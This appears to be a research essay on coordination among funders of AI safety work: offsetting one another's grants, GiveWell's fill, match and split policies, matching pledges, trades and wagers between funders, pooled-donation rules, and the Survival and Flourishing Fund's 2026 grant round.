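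For funders, the first group would be certain of Model A and the second would put it at 50 per cent. If the funders all trusted one another equally, they would all move to 75 per cent and want 75 per cent of the money in alignment. They could then offset one another's grants freely without changing that share. The problem arises when funders offset others' grants but ignore what those others know. Simnegar accepted that the even split was unattractive, but replied that a donor who doesn't offset while others do may end up with much less than a fair influence on the total.

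### Keeping a spread of one's own

Even if H is right about the field totals, it may want some alignment grants of its own, so that it can keep expert staff and change course later. Karnofsky adds that a funder can apply lessons from one cause to another, since an old, crowded field shows what kinds of organisation a young one may eventually need. A funder with several programmes can also advise donors whose best guesses differ from its own.

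80,000 Hours argues that information is worth more in a community because everyone can act on what one member learns. It guesses, very roughly, that a community should spend 5 to 30 per cent of its resources on finding things out.

These reasons support a modest programme, and the two-field model gives a rough idea of the harm one would do. Suppose R gives 200/0 and H keeps its credence of 0.6. The table compares each split with H's best choice, 0/100, and expresses the harm as the loss of money across both fields that H would consider equally bad.

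| H gives | Field totals | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | 210/90 | about $4 million |
| 50/50 | 250/50 | about $40 million |
| 60/40 | 260/40 | about $57 million |

It seems reasonable for H to spend a tenth of its budget on alignment to gain expertise and keep the ability to change course. Spending half seems too much, unless a small programme would teach H almost nothing. H has more reason to run a larger programme if R might leave, because alignment groups would then need another funder that already knew them, and less reason if R shares what it learns.

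### Whether a cancelled hedge is a loss

In the earlier example, R restored the totals to 90/60 after H's board had come to prefer 75/75. By H's estimate, the cancellation did as much harm as losing 2 per cent of the money in both fields, or about $3 million. Small departures from a funder's ideal do little harm in its view, but the harm rises quickly as the departures grow. When R had $200 million and moved last, the totals were 260/40 instead of H's ideal of 180/120. To H, that is as bad as losing about $59 million of the $300 million.

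R, at its credence of 0.9, considers 260/40 much better. If the two funders want the same future and disagree only about the facts, at most one of these estimates can be right. At a credence of 0.75, halfway between theirs, the two sets of totals are almost equally good. So if H has no reason to trust its own judgement over R's, it has hardly any reason to mind that R undid its hedge.

A disagreement about values can produce the same grants. Suppose both funders think the models equally likely, but R considers losing control to AI nine times as bad as a permanent dictatorship, while H considers it one and a half times as bad. Their priorities are then 90/10 and 60/40, as before, but no discovery about AI would show that either is mistaken. 80,000 Hours suggests giving some weight to what thoughtful people value, out of moral uncertainty, but that is a weaker reason to change priorities than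 evidence about the facts. If R cancels H's hedge, the result is better by R's values but worse by H's.

80,000 Hours also recommends giving way when you lose little and others gain a lot, even without an explicit bargain, because goodwill makes later cooperation easier. Judging by the model, such chances are common. If the totals stand at H's ideal of 180/120 and H moves $10 million to alignment, H loses the equivalent of $0.7 million by its own estimate, while R values the change at about $12 million.

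Most real disagreements mix facts and values. Coefficient Giving says that advising donors on how to divide money across its portfolio involves both moral judgements and empirical beliefs. H would therefore have to find out how much of R's preference for alignment comes from evidence H hasn't seen, and how much comes from a different view of which outcome would be worse.

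## The giver's dilemma and the policies meant to solve it

H can learn why R prefers alignment only if R is willing to explain, and donors who reveal their plans may end up paying more. Suppose Alice and Bob both like a charity that can use $X, and each would pay all of it if nobody else did. If Alice learns that Bob is about to give, she can spend her money on something else, and Bob can do the same if he learns her plans. So each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* named the problem in 2014. GiveWell's ideal solution was for both donors to be honest and pay half each.

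Investors want to be first into a promising company because early money buys a larger stake. But in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", according to Lightcone Commons, the platform on which several AI safety funders now share the cost of grants.

### When the favourite goes unfunded

Waiting can also leave the charity with nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 million each, and both think the best project is a $10 million audit of AI models for hidden loyalties. Alice's second choice is alignment research and Bob's is governance. Each thinks the audit would do 10 units of good, $10 million for their own second choice would do 8, and $10 million for the other's second choice would do 4. Half the money for a second choice does half the good, and anything above $10 million for the audit does no good.

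| What they do | Total good, as Alice sees it | Total good, as Bob sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays half of the audit | 16 | 16 |
| Alice pays for the audit, Bob funds governance | 14 | 18 |
| Bob pays for the audit, Alice funds alignment | 18 | 14 |
| Each funds a second choice | 12 | 12 |
| Each pays for the whole audit | 10 | 10 |

Alice would rather pay for the audit alone than see it go unfunded, but she would much rather Bob paid. If each expects the other to pay, neither does, and they end up with 12 units when they could have had 16. Suppose they can't communicate, and each must either pay for the whole audit or pay nothing. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each pays one time in five, so the audit goes unfunded 64 per cent of the time.

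Projects suffer most when several funders like them. A funder hedging between Models A and B should worry about this, because work that helps under both models is likely to appeal to supporters of each.

Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, thought an even split was best only for donors who trust their own judgement more than each other's. Alice and Bob could instead share what they know and look together for the next best use of the remaining money. If they still disagreed, they could divide that money between their separate second choices and be no worse off for having talked.

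### The compromise at $6.8 million

GiveWell's disagreement with the $1 million donor over SCI (the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative) was a real case of the dilemma. GiveWell's target for SCI's total funding was $6.3 million, and the donor's was $8.3 million. If the donor had said nothing and given at the end of the season, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million. Because the donor had shared the plan, GiveWell could have held the total to about $6.3 million.

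GiveWell set its target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two results. It thought that making full use of the information would antagonise the donor and discourage people from sharing their plans, and that ignoring it would be unfair to everyone else who relied on GiveWell's research. The donor accepted the compromise, under which half of the $1 million was additional funding and the other half displaced other gifts.

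The compromise depends on what the donor could have achieved by keeping quiet, so the donor gains nothing by exaggerating how much SCI needs. Other formulas lack that advantage. David Barry, another commenter, averaged the two targets, weighted by the money behind each. GiveWell could direct about $3.3 million and the donor had $1 million, which gives a target of $6.77 million. But if the donor had named $25 million as the ideal total, the same formula would have raised the target by $4.35 million, even though the gift was only $1 million. Barry preferred to cap the donor's ideal at $7.3 million, which gives a target of about $6.53 million and makes less than a quarter of the gift a real addition.

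### Fill, match or split

GiveWell could talk to one large donor but not to thousands of small ones, so Good Ventures needed a policy that the small donors could see and plan around.

Good Ventures could have waited until the end of the year and then topped up each charity. It was giving more than all individual donors combined, so it could probably have brought every charity to GiveWell's exact target. But a donor's gift to one charity would then have freed Good Ventures' money for the others, and every donor would in effect have supported GiveWell's overall allocation. GiveWell did not want to use the advantage of moving last this way. In 2014 Good Ventures announced its grants before most individuals gave, and GiveWell planned to alert donors during the giving season only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

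GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies. Good Ventures could fill whatever gaps remained after individuals had given, which GiveWell called funging. It could match individual gifts dollar for dollar, or it could split each gap, paying what seemed a fair share no matter what others did. The table shows how each policy would work for a $100 million gap if Good Ventures' fair share were half.

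| Policy | Total if individuals give $20 million | Total if individuals give $40 million | What one more dollar from an individual adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Match | $40 million | $80 million | $2 |
| Split | $70 million | $90 million | $1 |

Filling the charities' funding gaps gets them all the money they can use, and in the short run Good Ventures spends no more than it must. But it takes away individuals' reason to give. Though GiveWell thought most donors would not notice this unless told, it disliked making an offer that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

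Matching gives individuals the strongest incentive to give, but their choices then determine both how much Good Ventures gives and which charities receive it. Popular charities could get far too much money and unpopular ones far too little. Matching also doesn't fully double a donor's effect, because the matching dollar would otherwise have paid for something else. By the formula for displaced money, a matched dollar is worth 2V(X) − V(Y), where V(Y) is the value of Good Ventures' next best use of its money. If that use is as good as the charity, a matched dollar is worth no more than an unmatched one.

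Splitting is a compromise. An individual's dollar adds a dollar, and the charity is sure of a substantial sum, but part of the gap may stay open. GiveWell chose this policy for 2015, with an exception for needs it thought too important to leave to other donors. The amount it recommended was the greater of

100% × X and 50% × Y

where X is the total of the "must-fund" gaps and Y is the total of all the gaps that were clearly better than cash transfers and suited individual donors. X was $24.9 million. Half of Y was about $44.4 million, so Good Ventures' recommended total was $44.4 million. GiveWell assigned the money to the gaps in order of priority until it ran out.

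GiveWell deliberately chose a partly arbitrary share of 50 per cent, because basing the share on a forecast of what individuals would give would have amounted to filling the gaps they left. It seemed reasonable to GiveWell for one large donor with great conviction to supply half and for everyone else together to supply the rest.

GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the approach in 2016, and Good Ventures began giving to GiveWell's charities from a budget that did not depend on the size of their funding gaps. Karnofsky explained the change in a post for Open Philanthropy (2016). Open Philanthropy had come to think, very tentatively, that the last dollar it would ever give might do more good than a dollar given to these charities now. As a rough illustration, Karnofsky imagined four ways saved money might become five times as valuable, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least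 one comes true is about 34 per cent, which would be enough to favour saving.

Karnofsky recommended $50 million anyway, mostly because he did not want to cut grants sharply based on such unstable views. Splitting remained Open Philanthropy's default for the hardest coordination problems. But he thought he had been wrong to spend nearly all the time he had set aside for this decision on coordination, when the value of the last dollar mattered more. A foundation hedging between Models A and B could make the same mistake if it negotiated over shares of a field before deciding how much it valued the work.

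### Gaps that carry over

Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out that splitting prevents funging only if each year's gap is separate from the next. Suppose a charity's shortfall carries over from year to year. If a small donor gives $100, next year's gap is $100 smaller. Good Ventures pays half of that gap, so it gives $50 less. The gap carried into the following year is then $50 smaller, and Good Ventures gives $25 less that year.

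| Years after the gift | Share offset by Good Ventures | What remains of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 |
| 2 | 75% | $25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $12.50 |

Recalculating more often makes the problem worse. If a donor paid half of the remaining gap every day in December, a gap of $1 billion would shrink to about 47 cents by New Year's Eve even if no one else gave. A gift at the start of the month would have almost no effect on the final total.

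Real needs don't all wait. A child who goes without a bed net this year can't use this year's protection later. Let x be the share of unmet needs that lapse each year. A $100 gift then does lasting good only by meeting needs that would otherwise have lapsed. In the first year that comes to $100x. Good Ventures would have paid for half of what is left, so in the second year the gift saves another $50x(1 − x) of needs from lapsing. Adding up all the years gives a lasting effect of

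$200x ÷ (1 + x)

| Unmet needs that lapse each year | Lasting effect of a $100 gift |
|---|---|
| 10% | $18.18 |
| 25% | $40.00 |
| 50% | $66.67 |

If all unmet needs lapse within the year, the gift has its full $100 effect and splitting works as GiveWell hoped. The gift may achieve very little, however, if charities know when each need will lapse and meet the oldest first. Shulman considered a charity with $100 million of new needs every year. Good Ventures pays $50 million in the first year, $75 million in the second, and amounts approaching $100 million in later years. It eventually pays for every need about a year late, so a small donor's gift funds nothing that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

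Young charities can be an exception, since money this year may help them grow and use more next year. GiveWell acknowledged in 2014 that a gift might reduce Good Ventures' later grants, but it called the link indirect and rough because circumstances change so much from year to year. In 2015 it wrote that splitting avoided "any reality or appearance" of funging, and Shulman thought this assurance needed correcting. He suggested that the large donor could pay half of only each year's new needs, or subtract old unmet needs from its calculation.

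He was less sure that Good Ventures should avoid funging at all. If it had better uses for the money than bed nets, donors who displaced its grants might be doing more good than they realised.

In AI safety, how easily a large funder can offset another donor's gift depends on what the money buys. An alignment group that can't pay a researcher this year loses a year of that person's work, and the need mostly doesn't carry over to the next year. A group that wants to build up a reserve will still want one next year, so a large funder can much more easily offset a gift towards it.

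### Whether half was a fair share

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected to the reasoning behind splitting. Good Ventures was guarding against other donors who might take advantage of it, but Hoffman saw no reason for it to start that contest if they hadn't. He also thought that a foundation with so much more money than GiveWell's other donors should pay more than 80 per cent.

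Hoffman's most serious charge was that partial funding misled people. It implied that GiveWell's charities were among the best uses of Good Ventures' money, and also that there was not enough money to fund them fully. He thought it very unlikely that both were true. He called the result "funding gap theater" and suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled.

Karnofsky replied that current giving was a poor guide to a fair share. Individual donations would probably grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures paid for everything, and a share of half was within his range of guesses for the long run. He accepted that Good Ventures' own money would have done slightly more good with full funding, but he guessed that this gain would have been smaller than the loss from other donors moving to less effective charities.

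In his reply, Shulman returned to the case of donors who share a first choice. If Good Ventures pays for a whole project and others also give to it, the project gets more than Good Ventures wants. He argued that when two donors have the same first choice but different second choices, full cooperation means that neither pays for the first choice alone. In the audit example, Alice and Bob get 16 units each if they split the cost equally, but if one pays alone, one of them gets 14.

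Hoffman answered that donors can watch one another's gifts, and that any surplus can be subtracted from next year's estimate of a charity's needs. He also suggested that Good Ventures could promise full funding, at first pay only the gap it expected other donors to leave, and top up the charity later, even after the December giving season. This proposal is very similar to the filling policy that GiveWell had rejected, and it has the same drawback.

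The two sides also disagreed about what donors were doing. One participant believed that some donors had stopped funding these kinds of work as soon as they heard of Good Ventures' interest. Hoffman replied that GiveWell should have said so in 2015 if it was true, and that individual donations seemed to have kept growing. Neither had figures on how many people had withdrawn.

Hoffman worried more about attention than money. He knew of people who had avoided investigating a project because they thought Open Philanthropy had it covered. This could happen under any of the three policies. It could do considerable harm in a field as small as the study of AI-enabled concentration of power, where the few other people able to assess grants might look elsewhere once one funder announced its interest.

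Good Ventures now gives much more. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its commitments with Coefficient Giving at $4.5 billion over three years. Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding more good projects than it can pay for, and hopes other donors will help fund them. If he is right, the funding gap will keep growing, so a large donor can spend far more than half of any earlier estimate of it without making other gifts pointless.

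### Ali's mixed scheme

The economist Nageeb Ali had not come across splitting before he discussed it with Karnofsky, but he found it defensible, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). The large donor moves first and everyone else can see how much is left to raise, so nobody has to negotiate with thousands of people. Ali compared it to a rule of thumb for people who share a goal but can't talk to one another. Each of n people does 1/n of the work, and the job gets done if everyone follows the rule.

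Ali expected donors to take a year or two to notice that a large funder was filling the gaps they left. Players in laboratory games also need time to learn what their choices achieve. A gap-filling policy might therefore look successful at first and only later drive donors away.

The conversation also produced a policy that mixes splitting and filling. Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then pay part of what remained, for example half. If the gap is $100 million and individuals give $20 million, Good Ventures pays $50 million at first and $15 million later, so total funding is $85 million. If individuals give $40 million, the later payment falls to $5 million and total funding is $95 million. One more dollar from an individual therefore adds 50 cents to the total.

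Another version guarantees the charity at least 80 per cent of what it needs. With the same $100 million gap, the first $30 million from individuals only reduces Good Ventures' second payment, while every dollar after that adds a full dollar to the charity's funding. A donor would have to guess how much everyone else will give to know whether their own gift would increase the charity's total.

### Matches and conditional pledges in AI safety

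Funders of AI safety have used matching more openly than splitting. In 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund with a match. It offered $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million, and made the same offer to EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund. Open Philanthropy wanted both funds to depend less on its opinion of them. Without the match, the money would probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other grants for the long-term future, so the match did not create new money for that work.

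Open Philanthropy refused to match anyone who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or more than about $20 million a year to related work in general. It feared that matching such donors would leave the funds dependent on the existing major funders. The rule also stopped another large foundation from directing $2 of Open Philanthropy's money with each dollar of its own.

EA Funds had expected the Long-Term Future Fund to receive about $720,000 from the public in six months. Donors claimed the whole match by 21 December 2023, about four months after the offer began, so they had given at least $1.75 million. The match may have caused much of the increase over the forecast, but December is the busiest month for donations and the fund had also publicised a large shortfall. By 21 December, the Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its match. Open Philanthropy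 had offered the two funds equal sums, but other donors' preferences led to a very unequal division.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose largest backer is Jaan Tallinn, offers individual grantees a similar arrangement through matching pledges. Its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules. The S-Process, which SFF uses to turn advisers' evaluations into grants, gives extra weight to applicants who take part of their money as a match. Applicants choose the rate and the deadline. An applicant who chooses a rate of 0.25 must raise $4 for each dollar of the pledge, and gets more of this extra weight than one who chooses a rate of 4. Applicants can also exclude particular donors, such as a foundation that already supports them every year.

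SFF gives this extra weight because it expects pledges to attract outside money. But it also matches gifts from people who have never heard of the pledge, and gifts that donors had planned or promised before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards. In such cases the pledge attracts no new money and works much like an ordinary grant that arrives late.

A pledge can also have a threshold. In 2026 the research team Modeling Cooperation sought $26,000 in donations to claim an equal sum from SFF, and it had to raise at least $10,000 before SFF would pay anything. The appeal, *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*, promised donors that the match would double every dollar, but the effect of a donation depends on how much the team has already raised. A $1,000 donation brings in $10,000 from SFF if the team already has $9,000, and nothing from SFF if the team never reaches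 the threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, set a $6 million goal for its 2025 fundraiser. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and that SFF added $1.6 million in matching money. Nearly $1.3 million of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, when many people were trying to secure the full match. In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

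If the anonymous donor would have covered any shortfall, the December donors mostly saved that person money. They had no way of knowing this, so it can't have discouraged them, but it might next time if they come to expect someone to cover the shortfall. The gifts also roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and donors who look at those reserves may decide that MIRI needs less from them for the next few years.

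### Using these policies to protect a hedge

Suppose H, the foundation with $100 million and a credence of 0.6 in Model A, gives alongside many smaller donors who have $50 million between them. H wants total funding to be $90 million for alignment and $60 million for governance, or 90/60. If it fills, it waits for the others to give and then brings the totals to 90/60. If it matches, it adds $2 to the same cause for every dollar the others give. If it splits, it gives two-thirds of each target, or 60/40. Under a mixed policy based on Ali's, it gives the average of the filling and splitting amounts for each cause.

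| H's policy | Totals if the others give 40/10 | Totals if the others give 50/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | 90/60 | 90/60 |
| Match | 120/30 | 150/0 |
| Split | 100/50 | 110/40 |
| Mixed | 95/55 | 100/50 |

Matching is the worst choice for a hedger. It multiplies the other donors' preferences and can leave governance with nothing, which a hedge should prevent. H could offer a higher rate for governance gifts than for alignment gifts, but it would have to set the rates before knowing how people would respond. It would also need a cap, like the one on Open Philanthropy's 2023 match, to keep a popular appeal from using up its budget.

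Filling produces the exact mix H wants, as long as the smaller donors keep giving. By H's estimate, splitting is as bad as losing about $1.5 million when the others give 40/10, and about $6 million when they give 50/0. So filling is better only if it drives less than that amount out of AI safety, which is about 3 per cent of the others' $50 million in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. The mixed policy is as bad as losing about $0.4 million in the first case and $1.5 million in the second, but under it, smaller donors who move $10 million between the fields still shift the totals by $5 million.

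Splitting keeps H from offsetting other donors' gifts, but another large funder can still offset H's. In the first example of a cancelled hedge, H moved to 50/50 and R, with $50 million, restored the totals to 90/60. R could have done the same if H had announced its 50/50 division as a fixed share. H's shift changes the totals only if R also keeps to a fixed share.

If H offered to match R's governance grants to stop R from cutting them, the offer would probably backfire. Suppose H promises $40 million for governance plus a dollar for every governance dollar from R, with the rest of its budget going to alignment. R still wants governance to get $60 million in total, so it gives $10 million and H matches it. The totals are 90/60 again, but R now also controls part of H's budget.

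Conditional pledges are more useful for a project that both funders like, such as the audit. Alice could promise to pay half if Bob pays the other half before a deadline. If Bob agrees, each gets 16 units of good, and if he refuses, each gets 12, so he should agree. But he may doubt that Alice would leave the audit unfunded, since paying for it alone would give her 14 rather than 12. SFF's pledges are explicitly non-binding, so they can raise the same doubt. Alice's promise therefore works best if she has a reputation for letting pledges lapse when others don't pay their part, even for projects she wanted funded.

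## Agreements and joint funding rounds between funders who disagree

Alice's conditional pledge can work because she and Bob both want the audit. Funders who want different things can also reach agreements. In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord discussed two donors, one about to give to a campaign for gun rights and the other to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out. If both give to Oxfam instead, each funds something they consider worthwhile, and neither has to change their mind about guns. Ord called this moral trade, an exchange made possible by the parties' different moral views.

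H and R disagree mainly about facts, which gives them two options that Ord's donors lack. They can bet, because they expect different things to happen. They can also persuade each other, because at least one of them is misjudging the odds. If both came to put 75 per cent on Model A, they would want the same field totals and have nothing left to negotiate, so it makes sense for them to compare evidence before they discuss terms.

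However, if H adjusts its views whenever R sounds confident, R gains by sounding more confident than it is. Offering R a bet can help check this, since a funder that claims to be 95 per cent sure but is only 80 per cent sure should be reluctant to accept odds that match its claim.

### Compromises

When R has $200 million and the field totals are 200/100, any shift between the fields that pleases one funder displeases the other. To reach an agreement, they need a source of mutual gain, such as a project they both like, a harm one of them could avoid, or different expectations about the future.

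In a compromise, the funders pool money for a project that is neither's favourite. One candidate is better security for an AI system's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This matters under Model A because it makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere, and under Model B because it keeps thieves from stealing the system.

Suppose for now that each funder has X dollars. R thinks its favourite alignment project does a units of good per dollar and the compromise does c. Acting alone, R gets aX units. If both funders give everything to the compromise, R gets 2cX units. R should therefore agree if

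2cX ≥ aX, or c ≥ a/2

H makes the same calculation with its own estimates, so the compromise must be at least half as good as each side's favourite.

This rule assumes constant returns, and it also assumes that R sees no value in what H would otherwise have funded. If R values H's favourite at b units per dollar, the deal costs R those bX units too, and the condition becomes

c ≥ (a + b)/2

Suppose both funders give their own favourite 10 points and security 6, so security passes the simple test for both. If R gives H's favourite 1 point, R's real threshold is 5.5, and R should accept security as a compromise. If H gives R's favourite 4 points, H's real threshold is 7, and H should refuse. A funder with strong convictions therefore gains more from a compromise than one who half believes in the other model and doesn't much mind what the other funder does.

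Unequal budgets also change the threshold. Suppose H puts in $100 million and R $200 million, and each again places no value on the other's favourite. H needs the compromise to be at least a third as good as its own favourite, because every dollar it contributes brings in two of R's. R needs it to be at least two-thirds as good as its own. Diminishing returns raise both thresholds, since the pooled money goes to a single project, while a project that needs a minimum sum, like the $30 million laboratory, lowers them.

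Few projects would pass these tests if one funder cared only about animals and the other only about AI. Many more projects, including audits for hidden loyalties, would pass if one funder held model A and the other held model B.

### Trades

In a trade, each funder gives up something the other dislikes. Suppose R supports a plan to concentrate the most advanced AI research in one international laboratory, so that fewer teams can lose control of a system. H thinks this would make a coup easier. H supports wider access to powerful models as a check on whoever runs them, but R thinks this would multiply the chances of losing control. If both drop these plans and fund their second choices, each may be better off by its own estimate, even if there is no project they both support.

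A trade can also be one-sided, with one funder paying another to drop a grant. Suppose R plans to give $10 million to the laboratory, which it rates at 10 units of good per dollar, and rates its second choice at 9. H thinks the laboratory does 5 units of harm per dollar, considers R's second choice harmless but useless, and rates its own best project at 10. R would need about $1.1 million more for its second choice to compensate for not funding the laboratory. H would pay up to $5 million to prevent the laboratory grant. Any payment between those sums leaves both funders better off by their own estimates.

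H still has to believe that R would otherwise have funded the laboratory. H gains nothing by paying R to drop a plan R had already lost interest in. Worse, R could learn to announce plans that alarm H so that H will pay to stop them.

Offsetting the harm is a smaller step. R could go ahead with the laboratory but pay for independent checks on who can give the laboratory's systems orders. In return, H could pay for safety tests on the models it wants to make widely available. When only one funder's work harms the other's aims, the harmed funder has no similar concession to offer, so it must pay the other funder or rely on goodwill.

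### Wagers

Suppose R thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 testers will catch a widely used AI system pursuing a hidden long-term goal, and H thinks the chance is 20 per cent. They could agree that H will give R $10 million if it happens and R will give H $6.7 million if it doesn't. Each would expect to gain about $3.3 million.

These winnings are worth less than they look. If the discovery convinces H that Model A is right, H would have spent the $10 million on alignment anyway, so handing it to R changes little. A bet between funders with the same values is useful only to the extent that they still disagree after the result is known.

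Funging can also cancel the prize's effect. In the earlier case, R had $50 million and gave 50/0, while H had $100 million and gave 40/60, for totals of 90/60. If R wins $10 million from H, R gives 60/0 and H gives 30/60, so the totals are still 90/60. The prize makes a difference when each funder supports only one field, as when R has $200 million and H gives everything to governance. For it to matter in other cases, the terms would have to cover what H does with the rest of its budget.

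A wager can also work as insurance. H could pay R $1 million a year in return for a promise of $20 million for emergency legal and policy work if a government tries to replace its officials with loyal AI systems. H would do somewhat less good in ordinary years to avoid being short of money in the worst one.

Two funders can gain from a wager even when they agree about the odds. Suppose both think there is a 50 per cent chance that methods for reading an AI system's goals from its inner workings will soon work. R cares only about alignment, where a dollar does 10 units of good if the methods work and 2 if they fail. H cares only about governance, where a dollar does 4 units if the methods work and 8 if they fail, because governments would then have to restrain AI by law. They agree that H will give R $10 million if the methods work and R will give H $10 million if they fail. R expects to gain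 40 million units and H 20 million, because each pays when its money would do less good and receives when it would do more.

### Loans

A loan suits funders whose best opportunities come at different times. R might borrow $20 million from H to hire alignment researchers now, and repay it in 2030 for H to spend on governance work that can wait. Or H might borrow from R, if governments are about to write rules that will be hard to change later.

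However, R's reason for urgency makes its promise to repay less valuable. If advanced AI arrives before 2030, as R fears, the repayment may come too late to do any good. If H sees a 30 per cent chance that the repayment will come too late, it should ask for at least $28.6 million back to break even. R would probably agree to much more, because it expects to have little use for the money by then. For H, the loan is therefore partly a bet that advanced AI will arrive later than R expects.

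### Enforcing a promise between funders

In a compromise or a trade, both sides can pay on the same day, whereas in a wager or a loan, one side pays first and waits.

The debtor may run out of money, often for the same reason it owes the money. If R bets on fast progress in AI and progress stalls, R loses the bet, and its donors may also lose interest in AI safety. The debtor may also have the money but find a better use for it. If a dangerous system appears when R's repayment is due, R could sincerely believe that keeping its promise would do more harm than breaking it. A foundation that defaults for this reason is harder to shame than a business, which usually defaults for its own benefit.

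The funders could place the money with a third party when they make the agreement. That works for a wager, although the stakes sit idle until the wager is settled. It can't secure a loan, because the borrower needs to spend the money.

Reputation is the more practical safeguard. AI safety funders share grantees, staff and public standing, so a scandal at one can hurt the others, and a funder that cheats on an agreement may find nobody willing to share costs with it the next year. The threat of losing partners matters to a few large funders, but it would hardly affect thousands of small donors who move their gifts without telling anyone. When both sides of a bargain belong to one organisation, its managers can enforce the terms.

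### A rule for dividing pooled donations

Funders could also avoid separate bargains by agreeing on a general rule. Brandt and colleagues propose one for donors who have already set aside a fixed sum. Each donor says how much they will give and how much they value each charity. The donor's satisfaction with a division of the money is

u = the smallest value of (money the charity receives ÷ value the donor gives it)

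taken over all the charities the donor values at all. Economists call these Leontief preferences. They resemble a recipe, in which more eggs are no help to a cook who has run out of flour.

In the earlier example, one donor had $900 for charities A, B and C, and another had $100 for C and D. If each donor assigns a value of 1 to every charity they support, the rule selects the stable division described there, with $300 each for A, B and C and $100 for D. The first donor's satisfaction is then 300 and the second's is 100, and neither can raise their own satisfaction by moving their money.

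Brandt and colleagues call this division, of which there is always exactly one, the equilibrium distribution, and the method that selects it the equilibrium distribution rule. For donors with Leontief preferences, they also prove several useful properties:

- No other division would make one donor better off without making another worse off.
- No donor or group of donors can gain by misstating their preferences or giving less.
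- A charity never loses money because a donor gives more or comes to value that charity more highly.

The rule benefits unpopular causes. In another of their examples, ten donors have $30 each. Every donor supports one charity for a common disease and a different charity for a rare disease, and values the first twice as highly.

| How the donors divide their money | Common disease | Each rare disease |
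|---|---|---|
| Each chooses one charity | $300 | $0 |
| Each splits 2 to 1 without looking at the others | $200 | $10 |
| Equilibrium distribution rule | $50 | $25 |

With the rule, the common disease gets twice as much as each rare one, the ratio every donor wanted. Ten funders who all like alignment but each also care about a different neglected branch of governance would see the same shift.

### Why the shape of preferences matters

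Things look much worse if preferences are linear, meaning that a dollar does the same good however much a charity already has. In the $900 and $100 example, the only efficient division would then give all $1,000 to charity C and nothing to A, B or D, because both donors support C.

Brandl and co-authors proved in 2021 that, under linear preferences, no efficient rule that gives something to at least one approved charity of every donor can guarantee that donors never gain by misstating their preferences. This holds even if donors only approve or disapprove of each charity. Brandt and colleagues avoid this result by assuming a different kind of preference.

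Leontief preferences describe a hedge between fields better than linear ones do. H wants money in both alignment and governance, and would not be content with $300 million for one and nothing for the other. Linear preferences may fit better inside a field, where two alignment groups doing similar work can substitute for each other.

Neither assumption is quite right. A Leontief funder sees no value in another dollar for alignment once it considers governance scarcer. Under the logarithmic returns used for H and R, extra money for a well-funded field still does some good.

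With only two fields, the rule makes no difference to the outcome. If H's values are 0.6 for alignment and 0.4 for governance, and R's are 0.9 and 0.1, the rule gives $200 million of their $300 million to alignment and $100 million to governance. H and R already reach that division by responding to each other, but with the rule they could reach it in one step.

A third field that both funders like causes problems. Brandt and colleagues give an example that applies directly here. Suppose R and H have $6 million each. R cares equally about alignment and weight security, and H cares equally about governance and weight security. If returns are logarithmic, each funder prefers the division of money with the larger product of the amounts going to its two fields.

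| Division, in millions | Alignment | Weight security | Governance | R's product | H's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule selects | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| What both would prefer | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| If R claims to care only about alignment | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The shared field gets too little money because each funder ignores the benefit to the other. R can also gain by hiding its interest in security and leaving H to pay for it, which is the giver's dilemma again. The proof that funders do best by being honest therefore fails for funders like H and R in the area where they most need an agreement.

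### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

Funders in AI safety have begun to pool their decisions without any such proof. The largest recent example is the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in which Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both paid for grants. Manifund calls it SFF's first round with more than one funder, but there had probably been others, since SFF's announcement of an earlier round describes Tallinn as "the largest Funder". Tallinn was the only funder in 2025.

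SFF published its recommendations on 30 September 2026 and soon lowered the total from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. By mid-October, the list had 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million and Moskovitz's was $29.03 million. SFF warns that details may still change.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Advisers called recommenders draw a curve for each applicant, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. In the simulation, they take turns giving money to the applicant for whom their curves show the next dollar doing the most good. Funders' own figures also affect the final grants.

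The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes a main track and two others, focused on freedom and fairness, that have separate sets of recommenders. SFF had expected the freedom track to total $2 million to $4 million, but it came to $31.22 million. That was more than twice the main track's $13.49 million and exceeded the estimate for the whole round, which was $14 million to $28 million. Another funder who relied on those forecasts to balance the field would have been badly wrong.

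### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a similar process but leaves each funder in charge of its own money. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, describes two principles in *Lightcone Commons* (2026): funders pay for what they value most, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

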